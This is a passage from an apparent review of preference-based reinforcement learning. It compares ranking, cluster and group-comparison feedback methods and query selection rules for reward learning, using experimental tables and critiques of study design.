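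People sometimes cannot say which of two segments is better, or that the two are equal. One robot may walk fast but unsteadily while another walks slowly but safely, and a person may be unwilling to choose between them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the standard use of the Bradley-Terry model accounts for neither indifference nor this kind of incomparability. A system that collects separate comparisons can drop such a pair, but a sorting method cannot place the segment without an answer. If the person calls the pair equal just to move on, the software derives further pairs from a false tie. Choi and colleagues suggest that future methods could build a separate ranking for each quality that people care about.

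In a ranking, one wrong answer can also put several pairs in the wrong order. Suppose a segment belongs at the top of a list of 31 others, but the person says it is worse than the sixteenth. If every later answer is correct, the segment ends up just below the sixteenth, which makes 16 pairs wrong. With separate comparisons, the same mistake would make only one pair wrong.

In simulation, however, noise lowered LiRE's success rate less than that of separate comparisons with the linear score. Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the teacher's answers and changed the same share of ties into a preference for one segment or the other. On the lever, LiRE with 30% noise did better than separate comparisons with none. A misplaced segment still has many correct pairs (15 of the 31 in the example), which may protect the reward model.

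The test was harsh in that it reversed obvious answers as often as close ones. If people err mainly on close pairs, a mistake usually moves a segment only a few places in the ranking. The test did not cover a consistent bias, such as always ignoring how hard the robot presses, which would distort the whole ranking in the same direction.

### Trials with people

Comparing every new segment with a current favourite may also be more pleasant for people. Hwang and colleagues recruited 35 participants to train a running robot called the cheetah. Five trained it from scratch with 200 answers, and the other 30 adjusted a trained one with 20 answers. In the training from scratch, root comparison produced 48% more reward than separate comparisons, and sequential comparison produced 39% more.

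Participants rated their satisfaction at 2.2 out of 5 for separate comparisons, 3.0 for sequential comparison and 3.9 for root comparison. They said it was convenient to compare each new segment with the one they liked best. The differences in ratings were statistically significant, but the gains in training from scratch were measured with only five people.

Hwang and colleagues also trained a physical robot arm to place a block at a target, using 800 answers for each method after practice in simulation. The arm succeeded in 34% of attempts with separate comparisons, 41% with sequential comparison and 51% with root comparison. The reward model's accuracy rose in the same order, from 76% to 81% to 85%.

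For LiRE, the human evidence comes from a single annotator, who was one of the paper's authors. This person gave 200 answers for each method on a new version of the button task without the wall:

| Score function | Separate comparisons | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38% | 41% | 78% |
| Linear | 43% | 74% | 91% |

The ranking accounts for most of the gain here. It doubled the success rate with the standard score, while the linear score alone added five points. With the synthetic teacher on the same kind of task, the linear score alone helped much more than the ranking alone. The stored behaviour was also different, so the change may not be due to who gave the answers. The answers here came from one author, who knows what the method needs and so isn't a typical annotator. One person's answers also can't show how well rankings work when people disagree.

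### Rankings from a vision-language model

The cost of asking a long ranking question changes when an AI model answers it instead of a person. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that accepts images and text, to judge single images of a simulated robot arm. In each request, the model either chose between two images or ranked three, four or five. The researchers fitted each set of rankings twice, once as whole rankings and once split into pairs.

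Every method received 728 answers per run on each of three tasks, with five runs per setting. These are the average success rates in per cent:

| Question | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two images | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 |
| Rank three, fitted whole | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 |
| Rank three, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 |
| Rank four, fitted whole | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 |
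| Rank four, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
| Rank five, fitted whole | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 |
| Rank five, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 |

Runs trained on pairwise choices performed in the middle of the range of runs trained on rankings. A ranking of five images supplies ten pairs, so the five-image runs had up to 7,280 training pairs, compared with 728 for the pairwise runs, but they did no better overall. Picking the best ranking size for each task after seeing the results makes rankings look better than they are, because rankings then get six chances to do well and pairwise choices get one. The results also don't support fitting rankings whole rather than splitting them into pairs, since none of the nine matched comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

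LiRE's derived pairs were far more useful than these. The two studies differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that LiRE's rankings were more accurate, since pairs derived from a ranking repeat its mistakes. LiRE builds its lists from pairwise answers by a nearly perfect teacher, while the vision-language model had to order several similar images at once and could not declare a tie.

On the door task, Katkuri and colleagues increased the number of three-image rankings from 182 to 910, and mean success rose from 25% to 62%. They did only three runs at each budget. Success rose from 65% to 75% in the first run and from 0% to 100% in the second, and stayed at 10% in the third. It is plausible that more rankings help, but the size of the gain is very uncertain because almost all of it came from the second run.

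The choice of images may matter as much as the number of rankings. In the door test, the software had picked images that showed different stages of the task. When Katkuri and colleagues used this selection method on the drawer with 182 rankings, three runs averaged 93% success, compared with 27% for images picked at random. Those 182 rankings, each of three selected images, did about as well as the 728 pairwise choices between random images.

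## Clusters of behaviour compared at once

A person who builds a ranked list still judges one new segment at a time. Many of an agent's states look alike and deserve about the same reward, so judging them as a group should be quicker. Zhang and colleagues base their method, CLRVis ("cluster rankings with visual assistance"), on this idea.

### From a map of states to training pairs

People using CLRVis judge still images of single states, not segments. Each round of feedback has six steps:

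1. The agent follows its current policy for part of each episode and then switches to random actions. The random part adds variety, because agents had sometimes got stuck on poor behaviour when the states were too similar.
2. The software describes each state by a list of numbers, its embedding. Some of the numbers come from a network trained to give similar images similar values. After the first round, others come from the reward model, so that states with similar predicted rewards also end up close together.
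3. A program called t-SNE turns the embeddings into a flat map of 2,000 points, on which it tries to keep neighbours together.
4. The person moves the mouse over the points to see the images, circles groups of states that seem about equally good, and types in the order of the groups.
5. The software pairs every state with every state in the other groups and marks the one from the higher group as better.
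6. The reward model trains on these pairs using the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

Zhang and colleagues also asked people to give each cluster an average reward, which people found difficult, and to compare only two clusters, which worked less well than ranking several.

The map became easier to use as training went on. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a dot, states with similar rewards moved closer together over eight rounds of feedback. The agent's reward rose quickly in the early rounds and slowly in later ones, so cluster rankings have diminishing returns too.

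### What 4,000 derived pairs are worth

Five ranked groups of 20 states give 4,000 pairs, because there are ten ways to choose two of the groups and each choice gives 20 × 20 pairs:

$$\frac{5 \times 4}{2} \times 20 \times 20 = 4{,}000$$

With groups of 40, the same ranking would give 16,000 pairs, although the person would still have put only five things in order.

Five groups can be ranked in 120 ways, so their order carries at most $\log_2 120$, or 6.9 bits. The person also conveys information by choosing which states go in each group. For 100 states divided into five ranked groups of 20, the grouping and the order together carry at most about 219 bits. The actual amount is lower because the map has already sorted much of the data. By comparison, 4,000 separate answers could carry up to 4,000 bits and cover up to 8,000 different states. The cluster ranking also doesn't compare the 950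 pairs of states that share a group, so the reward model can't learn from it which members of a group are better.

Treating many related pairs as independent evidence can cause overfitting. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes this problem in the training of InstructGPT, a language model, for which people ranked several responses to the same prompt. Because the pairs from one ranking were so closely related, the developers processed all of them together as a single training item.

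Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem with robots in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When they trained on every cross-group pair, as CLRVis does, the policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour. They now draw only as many pairs as the larger group has members, using each member at least once, so two groups of 20 give 20 training pairs instead of 400.

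A single mistake in ranking the groups makes many pairs wrong. Swapping two neighbouring groups in the example reverses 400 of the 4,000 pairs. Even when the groups are ranked correctly, some pairs will be wrong if states are placed in the wrong group. Suppose five of the 20 states in each of two neighbouring groups belong in the other group. Of the 400 pairs between them, 225 are right, 25 are reversed, and 150 record a preference between states that are about equally good.

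### How long pairwise learning takes to catch up

Because of such errors, Zhang and colleagues expected comparing clusters to work better when human time was short, and separate comparisons to work as well or better when it was plentiful. They tested this on three simulated robots with new goals. The Reacher, a robot arm, had to stay close to a fixed dot; the Cheetah had to stand on its head; and the Swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe.

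With little human time, the cluster method did much better than pairwise learning on Reacher and Cheetah. The two methods tied on Swimmer, where both soon matched an agent trained on the true reward. When Zhang and colleagues gave pairwise learning far more human time on Reacher and Cheetah, it still ended up slightly below the cluster method.

On Reacher, pairwise learning took 3,345 seconds of human time to reach its best result, and the cluster method reached the same level in 1,330 seconds, about 2.5 times as fast. On Cheetah, pairwise learning took 12,489 seconds and the cluster method took 1,800, about 7 times as fast.

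Some assumptions favoured pairwise learning. Its simulated answers were always correct and were assumed to take three seconds each, the low end of what Christiano and colleagues had measured for clips. At that speed, the Cheetah result corresponds to about 4,160 answers. A person would have had to give one every 0.43 seconds to match the cluster method's time, so a somewhat faster annotator would still have taken longer.

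The design also favoured clusters because the pairwise baseline compared single states, which Christiano and colleagues had found less useful than clips. A baseline that compared clips might have caught up sooner.

The reward models also received different amounts of training. According to its listed settings, the cluster method's reward model received 500 updates per round after the first round, in batches of 500 pairs. The baseline's reward model made two passes through its answers in batches of 50, or 40 updates for 1,000 answers. In the LiRE experiments, longer training alone had clearly improved the results of separate comparisons, so part of the cluster method's lead may have come from these settings.

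In the long test, agents trained with the cluster method also got more practice per second of human time. Pairwise learning worked best with many comparisons per round, which used up human time faster and allowed fewer rounds of training. Zhang and colleagues accept this difference because they consider computing time less valuable than human attention. Their long experiments took about 60 hours of computing, compared with six for the short ones, mainly because the cluster method ran for so many rounds.

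Most of the cluster feedback came from a program. It grouped nearby points on the map and discarded groups that were small or unusually varied. It then chose groups whose average true rewards were evenly spaced and ranked them by those averages. A person doesn't know the averages, so they may choose less useful groups or put them in the wrong order.

A real person used the interface on Reacher and Swimmer, in three runs per task compared with five for the program. Results on Reacher were about the same. The person did better on Swimmer, but only because one of the simulated runs went badly. Nobody repeated the Cheetah experiment with a person because it would have taken too long. The sevenfold speed-up therefore comes from simulation, except for the time per ranking, which was measured by timing a person over a few rounds. The cluster method probably saves time on tasks like these, but three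 tasks and a weak baseline are not enough evidence to say how much.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested cluster feedback without a map or derived pairs. Software sorted states and actions into clusters, and a synthetic teacher either scored each cluster or picked whichever of two had the higher average reward. The alternatives included comparisons of 50-step segments. Each dataset contained 10,000 segments or 10,000 clusters. Across ten tasks, the two kinds of cluster feedback generally produced the best agents, with exceptions such as Swimmer. Cluster scores were less sensitive to noise than segment comparisons.

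Judging clusters can therefore be useful even when each answer supplies only one training item. But the teacher knew every cluster's average reward exactly, and Metz and colleagues say such feedback would be hard to collect from people. Budgets of 10,000 are also far above the range in which Zhang and colleagues saw the biggest advantage.

### Comparing groups of video clips

Kompatscher and colleagues extended the idea from still images to clips of behaviour. Their software measures how similar two clips are with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to line it up with the other. It then uses hierarchical clustering to merge the most similar clips into small groups, and those into progressively larger ones. This gives the person groups at several levels of detail.

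The interface has two linked views. The exploration view on the left shows the hierarchy as a ring-shaped chart, with single clips on the inside and larger groups towards the outside. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which the predictions of several reward models differ. Coloured lines show earlier answers. Clicking on two groups opens their videos side by side in the comparison view on the right. The person can remove clips that don't fit or move them to the other group before choosing the better group.

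Using a hierarchy avoids some of the problems with maps. In ten test cases, groups taken from the hierarchy varied significantly less in true reward than groups found on a t-SNE map. The person also doesn't have to draw the groups by hand.

To test the interface, Kompatscher and colleagues simulated three annotators on six tasks, with five runs per setting and a budget of 400 comparisons. One annotator compared single clips chosen by the software. Another compared groups chosen by the software, with up to eight clips each. The last imitated a person exploring the chart, and looked for comparisons that covered the whole range from bad behaviour to good. The table shows the average final reward, and higher is better on every task:

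| Task | Separate pairs | Groups chosen by software | Groups found by exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| Cheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Two-legged walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| Mountain car | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| Grid world | 762 | 712 | 770 |

Exploring did better than comparing separate pairs on every task, though by only about 1% on the last two. The results for the Cheetah and the walker varied so much between runs that the standard deviation was larger than the average.

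Kompatscher and colleagues report a statistically significant overall improvement of 69%, measured after rescaling the rewards so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1. On that scale, they report that software-chosen groups did 41.3% better than separate pairs and that exploring did 28.04% better than software-chosen groups. Neither of these smaller differences was statistically significant. They add up to 69.34%, which matches the overall figure and suggests that the percentages are differences on the rescaled axis, not ratios of reward.

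The simulation also measured feedback in comparisons instead of human time. Watching two groups of eight clips takes longer than watching two clips, so the same number of comparisons takes more effort when people compare groups.

In the main simulation, 400 comparisons produced an average of 400 training pairs for the pairwise annotator, 690 for the exploring one and 1,209 for the one with software-chosen groups. When Kompatscher and colleagues limited every annotator to the same number of training pairs, software-chosen groups scored about 0 on the rescaled axis, significantly worse than the 0.58 for separate pairs. A pair derived from a group was therefore less useful than a pair compared directly.

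Exploring scored 0.92 in this test, but its lead over separate pairs was not statistically significant. The simulated explorer also found its comparisons using the groups' true average rewards, which a person would not know. Much of its advantage probably came from choosing better comparisons rather than from getting more pairs out of each one.

### Ten people and a hopping robot

The study with human users had ten participants, each with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. Each participant trained the simulated hopper twice, once with ordinary pairwise comparisons and once with the group interface, in an order that varied between participants. After half an hour of instruction and practice with both tools, they gave feedback for 21 minutes with each. Kompatscher and colleagues told them to follow the software's suggestions about two thirds of the time when using the group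 interface.

| | Pairwise | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in the same time | baseline | 86.7% more |
| Pairs that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average final reward | 648 | 1,043 |

The higher reward was not statistically significant. The group interface produced the better agent for seven of the ten people, and it produced the four best agents in the study. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an announcement from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), describes the improvement with human users as up to 60% and acknowledges that few people took part, but 61% is the average improvement, and individual results varied widely.

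People plausibly make slightly fewer errors when they judge a whole group of clips, because random misjudgements of single clips partly cancel. The simulated annotators also made slightly fewer errors with groups. But the count of extra training pairs includes derived pairs, which the simulations suggest are worth less than separate answers.

Users rated the group interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use. The person who trained the best agent said the group interface allowed more comparisons and a better choice of videos, but also found it more mentally demanding. Users spent only 21 minutes with each tool, so the study can't show whether the extra effort would slow people down over several hours.

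The researchers also used the interface themselves to teach three behaviours that have no programmed reward. The cheetah learned to stand up from 601 training pairs in about 35 minutes (3.5 seconds per pair), the walker learned to do the splits from 616 in 40 minutes (3.9 seconds), and the hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 in 34 minutes (2.0 seconds). Comparing clips separately takes three to five seconds per pair, so grouping was clearly faster only for the hopper. These times include exploring the chart, which may have led to more useful comparisons, but the researchers did not teach the same behaviours with separate comparisons to check this.

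### Groups that share a known purpose

Comparing groups of trajectories can work very well when the software can use what each group's members have in common. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to search a house for objects while balancing five goals, such as speed, safety and thorough exploration. The robot could follow any set of weights on these goals, so human answers only had to identify the weights a person wanted. Each question showed two groups of trajectories, with the same weights used throughout each group.

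The team measured how closely the estimated weights matched those chosen by experts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| What people compared | Answers | Trajectories shown | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single trajectories | 50 | 100 | 0.36 |
| Two single trajectories | 500 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Two groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.94 |
| Two groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.86 |

Twenty-five comparisons between small groups of trajectories worked better than 500 comparisons between single trajectories, even though people saw only a tenth as many trajectories. Seeing two examples of each style makes it easier to tell whether a robot is cautious or just happened to avoid the furniture once. Larger groups did not help further when the total number of trajectories stayed the same, because people then gave fewer answers.

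However, the pairwise result is suspiciously poor. In examples that experts wrote for the study, the most important goal often gets a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. Against weights like these, weighting all five goals equally would score 0.71 without any human answers, while pairwise learning scored only 0.59 after 200 answers. The pairwise method also produced the most lopsided weights of any method, which suggests that it put nearly all the weight on one goal, often the wrong one. A better way of fitting the same answers might have removed much of the gap.

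Further human judgements also favoured groups, but by a smaller margin. People shown pairs of trajectories made for different scenarios picked the intended one 65% of the time when its weights came from groups of two, and 55% of the time when they came from single trajectories. Guessing would give 50%. These groups are much cleaner than clusters found by appearance because the software generated each one from a single set of weights, which is possible only when the reward's components are known.

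### When clusters mislead

Comparing clusters saves time only if behaviours that look alike are about equally good. A still image of a robot hand holding a cup may look the same whether the grip is gentle or strong enough to break the cup. If both kinds of state end up in one cluster, the software ranks them equally, and a larger cluster repeats the mistake in more pairs.

Zhang and colleagues partly guard against this by adding the reward model's embedding to the map, which can separate states that look alike but differ in predicted reward. But if the reward model does not already distinguish similar-looking states, the map may keep them together, and a person who circles them as one group gives the model no feedback for telling them apart.

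Still images also fail when the value of a state depends on what comes before or after it. A hopper that is upside down might be halfway through a good backflip or in the middle of a fall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest extending their method to clips, which Kompatscher and colleagues did. But a measure that stretches time to align two clips can place a slow movement close to a fast one, even when the person cares about speed.

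The map can also be wrong about which states are alike. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that t-SNE can draw misleading clusters, and that moving a single data point can be enough to disrupt the clusters it draws. On real and artificial data, t-SNE also often placed distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. This is a serious problem for reward learning because the outlier may be the agent's first success. If the person circles it along with the failures around it, the reward model learns that the success was no better than the failures.

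t-SNE can also miss clear clusters. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents datasets where this happened even after the t-SNE developers' usual settings had been adjusted. A person can check a suspicious group by looking at its images one by one, but this takes up the time that clustering was meant to save.

Even accurate clusters can lead to questions that are too easy. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk. At first most clips show it falling over, and the obvious comparison is between standing and lying down. If people make only that comparison, the robot learns to stand still. People also need to say that crawling forwards is better than lying still. To do that, they have to look for smaller differences between clips that a broad cluster would group together.

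Some preferences apply to a group but not to any of its members. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) gives the example of an image generator asked for pictures of a software engineer. A person may have no preference between a picture of a woman and one of a man, but still prefer a varied set to one that shows only men. Splitting that preference into comparisons between single pictures would teach the reward model preferences that the person doesn't have. The paper's method compares the average score of one group with that of the other.

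Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round, and doubt that their chart would work for very large collections such as the outputs of language models. They also warn that when an interface collects more feedback in each answer, a careless annotator can add more noise.

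## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

In the simulations of group comparisons, much of the benefit seemed to come from finding better comparisons rather than from deriving extra pairs. Software can also try to find better comparisons when people judge one pair at a time. A thousand stored segments form 499,500 different pairs, and a person may have time to judge 500 of them, so the software uses a query selection rule to choose which pairs to show.

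### The main rules

Uniform sampling gives every pair the same chance of being selected for comparison. It needs no calculation and no reward model, so a more elaborate rule is only worth using if it works better.

Disagreement sampling looks for pairs on which several reward models make different predictions. Christiano and colleagues trained three models, each on a different random sample of the answers collected so far. Their software drew ten times as many random pairs as it needed and kept the ones with the highest variance,

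$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(p_i - \bar p\right)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that model $i$ gives segment A of winning and $\bar p$ is the average of the three.

Entropy sampling needs only one reward model. It picks the pairs for which the model's predicted answer has the highest entropy $H(p)$, measured in bits. These are the pairs where $p$, the predicted chance that one option is preferred over the other, is closest to 50%.

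A prediction can be close to 50% because the software does not know what the person wants, or because the person would find the two segments about equally good. Asking the question helps only in the former case. Expected information gain separates the two. Given $M$ candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far,

$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the person's reward function were known.

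Suppose three reward models rate two candidate pairs. On pair 1, they put segment A 0.2 points above segment B, level with it, and 0.2 points below it. On pair 2, they put A 2 points above B, level with it, and 2 points below it. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these gaps into chances that A wins:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Disagreement | Entropy of the average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
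| Pair 1 | 55% | 50% | 45% | 0.002 | 1 bit | 0.005 bits |
| Pair 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 0.097 | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |

The software picks pair 2 if it ranks the pairs by disagreement or by information gain. Entropy is the same for both pairs, whether the software calculates it from the average prediction or from model 2 alone. The answer to pair 1 will be close to a coin toss whichever model is right, so it will give almost no evidence about which one is. The answer to pair 2 will be strong evidence against either model 1 or model 3.

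These rules score each pair separately, but software usually asks questions in batches, and the 50 most uncertain pairs may all be versions of the same question. Coverage rules try to spread the batch out. They describe each pair by the states in its two segments and choose a set $C$ of pairs that keeps every candidate $x$ close to some chosen pair $c$:

$$\min_{C} \; \max_{x} \; \min_{c \in C} \lVert x - c \rVert$$

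Finding the best set of pairs is too slow, so the software builds a good one greedily, one pair at a time. Under hybrid rules, it first shortlists uncertain pairs and then chooses a varied set from the shortlist.

### Tests against random questions

The evidence that selecting comparisons helps in deep reinforcement learning is mixed. Christiano and colleagues compared their disagreement rule with random questions, using 700 synthetic answers on the robots and 5,500 in Atari. They kept all three reward models in both cases, so the test separates the effect of choosing questions from the benefit of averaging several models. On some tasks, agents did worse with the disagreement rule than with random questions. The team called the rule a crude approximation and said that software should ideally estimate how useful each answer would be.

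A year later, Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement did not improve on uniform sampling in Atari and slowed updates to the reward model. They therefore used uniform sampling for all their Atari results.

Uncertainty-based selection did better in the B-Pref benchmark. Lee and colleagues compared six selection rules on a single task, the walking four-legged robot, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 questions and ten runs per setting. The two uncertainty-based rules, disagreement and entropy, both beat uniform sampling. Coverage on its own did not, and it made selection slower.

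In the same study, when the teacher could call two similar segments equal, the uncertainty rules led to more ties than the other rules but still produced better agents. Lee and colleagues suggest that answers about uncertain pairs are informative even when the answer is a tie. That is plausible, since training on a reliable tie corrects a reward model that had wrongly predicted a gap between the segments. But the teacher here was a program that could measure the difference exactly, and a person who can't see a difference might pick a segment anyway.

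Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained a simulated cheetah to balance the wishes of two synthetic teachers with different priorities. Each teacher answered 300 questions, which the software chose either uniformly or by entropy from a pool ten times as large. Over five runs, choosing by entropy stayed slightly ahead. Segment length mattered more. With the same number of questions, the agent improved faster early on with segments of 35 steps or a single step but then plateaued, while with segments of 50 steps it kept improving.

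That small margin may not mean much, because Adikari and colleagues drew every question from a store of exploratory behaviour collected before the main training. Neither rule could therefore choose questions about anything the agent learned later.

Outside deep reinforcement learning, good selection can matter a lot. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), replacing the method's chosen questions with random ones slowed learning significantly and often made the results more variable. Recent results for language models are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) concludes that random selection is hard to beat, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that actively chosen pairs produced significantly stronger models than pairs chosen by fixed rules of thumb.

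So choosing comparisons by uncertainty can work well, but sometimes it does no better than choosing at random. Asking about an uncertain comparison can be a waste for at least three reasons, and researchers have proposed a remedy for each.

### Pairs too close to judge

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot learning how fast a person would like it to reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be the person's favourite. If the robot chooses questions to eliminate half the possibilities, it might ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would be ideal, but the person can't give one because nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

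A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second divides the range at 5, as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 does, but is much easier for the person to make. Suppose their favourite speed is 3, and the reward falls by one for each metre per second away from it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they pick 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time, but they pick 2 over 8 in 98% of cases.

Bıyık and colleagues criticise volume removal, a rule then popular in robotics that picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. They proved that a pair of identical clips is an optimal question under this rule. With two options, the score depends only on the average prediction and is highest at 50%, which identical clips always give. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at another question before finding this one. Information gain doesn't have this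 problem, because identical clips have a gain of zero.

The team compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. They simulated 100 people per task, each with different weights on a short list of known features. Information gain learned the weights faster on every task. The simulated people also made far fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, though only slightly fewer than with random questions. Random questions rarely pair options that are hard to choose between, which is one reason they are a strong baseline.

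In the trials with people, 15 participants answered questions about the car and the tossing robot, and 12 about a physical arm. Each person got 15 questions from each rule, in random order. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks, and on the two simulated tasks they also preferred the resulting behaviour. A longer study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), again found that information gain led to faster learning, and that it reduced wrong answers mostly in the early questions.

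This remedy requires a good model of when people find a question hard, and a set of candidate reward functions that represents the remaining uncertainty about the reward. Building that set is manageable when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. For a neural network with many thousands of parameters, three models trained on resampled data are a poor substitute for such a set.

Much of the deep reinforcement learning evidence doesn't account for this problem. A synthetic teacher that never errs compares 4.9 with 5.1 as reliably as 2 with 8, so tests with such teachers probably overstate the benefit of rules that select close comparisons.

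### Behaviour that the policy has left behind

A question that is easy to answer may still be about something the agent no longer does. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) try to explain why carefully chosen questions are often barely better than random ones. They argue that many algorithms store old behaviour and draw questions from all of it, so the answers improve the reward model in general but not for the behaviour the current policy produces.

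The first demonstration used a small task where an agent crosses an empty square to reach a goal. The agent got eight answers in total, each about segments of five steps. Both uniform and disagreement sampling tended to pick segments from places that the current policy did not visit. Picking recent segments worked much better.

The fix takes very little code. PEBBLE, the baseline algorithm, normally picks the pairs it asks about from a store of 100 trajectories. Hu and colleagues' method, policy-aligned selection, keeps only the latest 10 on most tasks, or the latest 30 or 60 on robot-arm tasks, and picks pairs from these at random.

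An experiment on three walking and running tasks changed only the rule for selecting questions. The current policy was unlikely to produce the actions in the segments PEBBLE selected, and much more likely to produce those in policy-aligned questions. Agents trained with policy-aligned questions also did considerably better. Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the full store, which included old behaviour.

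Hu and colleagues support the idea with a simple error bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over the behaviour that the current policy produces, $\gamma$ the discount that the agent applies to each later step, and $\alpha$ the error the algorithm makes when it adds up future rewards. Then

$$\text{error in the policy's estimated value} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

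With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1 point in total. The bound does not include reward errors on behaviour that the policy never shows. But it covers only how well the algorithm evaluates its current policy. To improve, the agent also has to judge actions it does not yet take, so some accuracy outside its current behaviour must be useful.

I don't think misalignment can be the whole explanation for the puzzle.

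Christiano and colleagues drew their pairs from trajectories the policy had just produced, and Ibarz and colleagues took clips from the most recent round of training. Both teams were therefore already asking about the policy's current behaviour, but disagreement sampling brought them little or no benefit.

### When the reward model does not know what it lacks

Every uncertainty rule relies on the software's estimate of its uncertainty, which is poor early in training. Three reward models trained on overlapping samples of the same few answers can all make the same wrong predictions. Disagreement sampling will then skip the pairs that would expose the mistake.

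*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in which the robot first learns from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup well away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot may then infer with high confidence that distance from people is unimportant. If it then selects questions by information gain, it uses the first few to correct that error.

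Their method corrects the belief before asking anything:

1. The software sorts the features of the task into three groups: those that the demonstrations taught well, those they left underspecified, and those that are irrelevant. It detects underspecified features from the variation in the demonstrations and uses a language model to filter out irrelevant ones.
2. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the underspecified ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero.
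3. It selects pairs by information gain as usual. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is now about the underspecified features, so the rule picks pairs that differ in those.
4. It can also tell the person which features to concentrate on.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying objects over a cluttered surface, the corrected starting belief beat standard information gain by 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and missing features. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after 4 questions in one combination. Most of the benefit seemed to come from discarding the misleading evidence, since correcting only the irrelevant features helped less.

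In these simulations, when one feature was underspecified, telling people what to look at helped at first, but performance then declined as more of these guided answers came in. Someone who looks only at the distance from people gives no information about how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright.

Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks with the old or corrected belief and with or without guidance, in all four combinations. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. Guidance also made the questions easier to answer. The software in this study had the correct list of underspecified features, so the result doesn't show what happens when the list is wrong. In the simulations, wrongly marking a well-taught feature as underspecified discarded good evidence, and the robot needed extra answers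 to recover it.

### A steeper curve or a head start

Choosing comparisons well could in principle change the shape of the budget curve. If a person never made a mistake, each answer to a well-chosen question about the robot's speed could halve the remaining range, so ten answers would narrow a range of 10 metres per second to about one centimetre per second. Random questions would narrow it far more slowly.

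With realistic answers, this advantage eventually disappears. Once the range is narrow, any question that divides it compares options the person likes almost equally, so the answers become nearly random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, any one answer can provide only a limited amount of information about a feature's weight, so $n$ well-chosen answers provide at most $n$ times as much as the best single answer. The square-root law therefore still holds, and better questions reduce only the constant factor, though the reduction can be large.

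Hu and colleagues' results at several budgets mostly fit this picture. The scores are average returns over five runs:

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | Hu and colleagues | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| | 100 | 389 | 803 | |
| | 150 | 571 | 862 | |
| Cheetah, running | 60 | 301 | 529 | 812 |
| | 100 | 521 | 653 | |
| | 140 | 499 | 648 | |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
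| | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | |

On the first three tasks, the lead over PEBBLE was largest at the smallest budget. As the budget grew, it fell from 467 points to 292 on the walker and from 237 to 86 on the four-legged robot. The walker did better with 60 answers than PEBBLE's walker did with 150, and the four-legged robot needed about 600 answers to match what PEBBLE achieved with 1,000.

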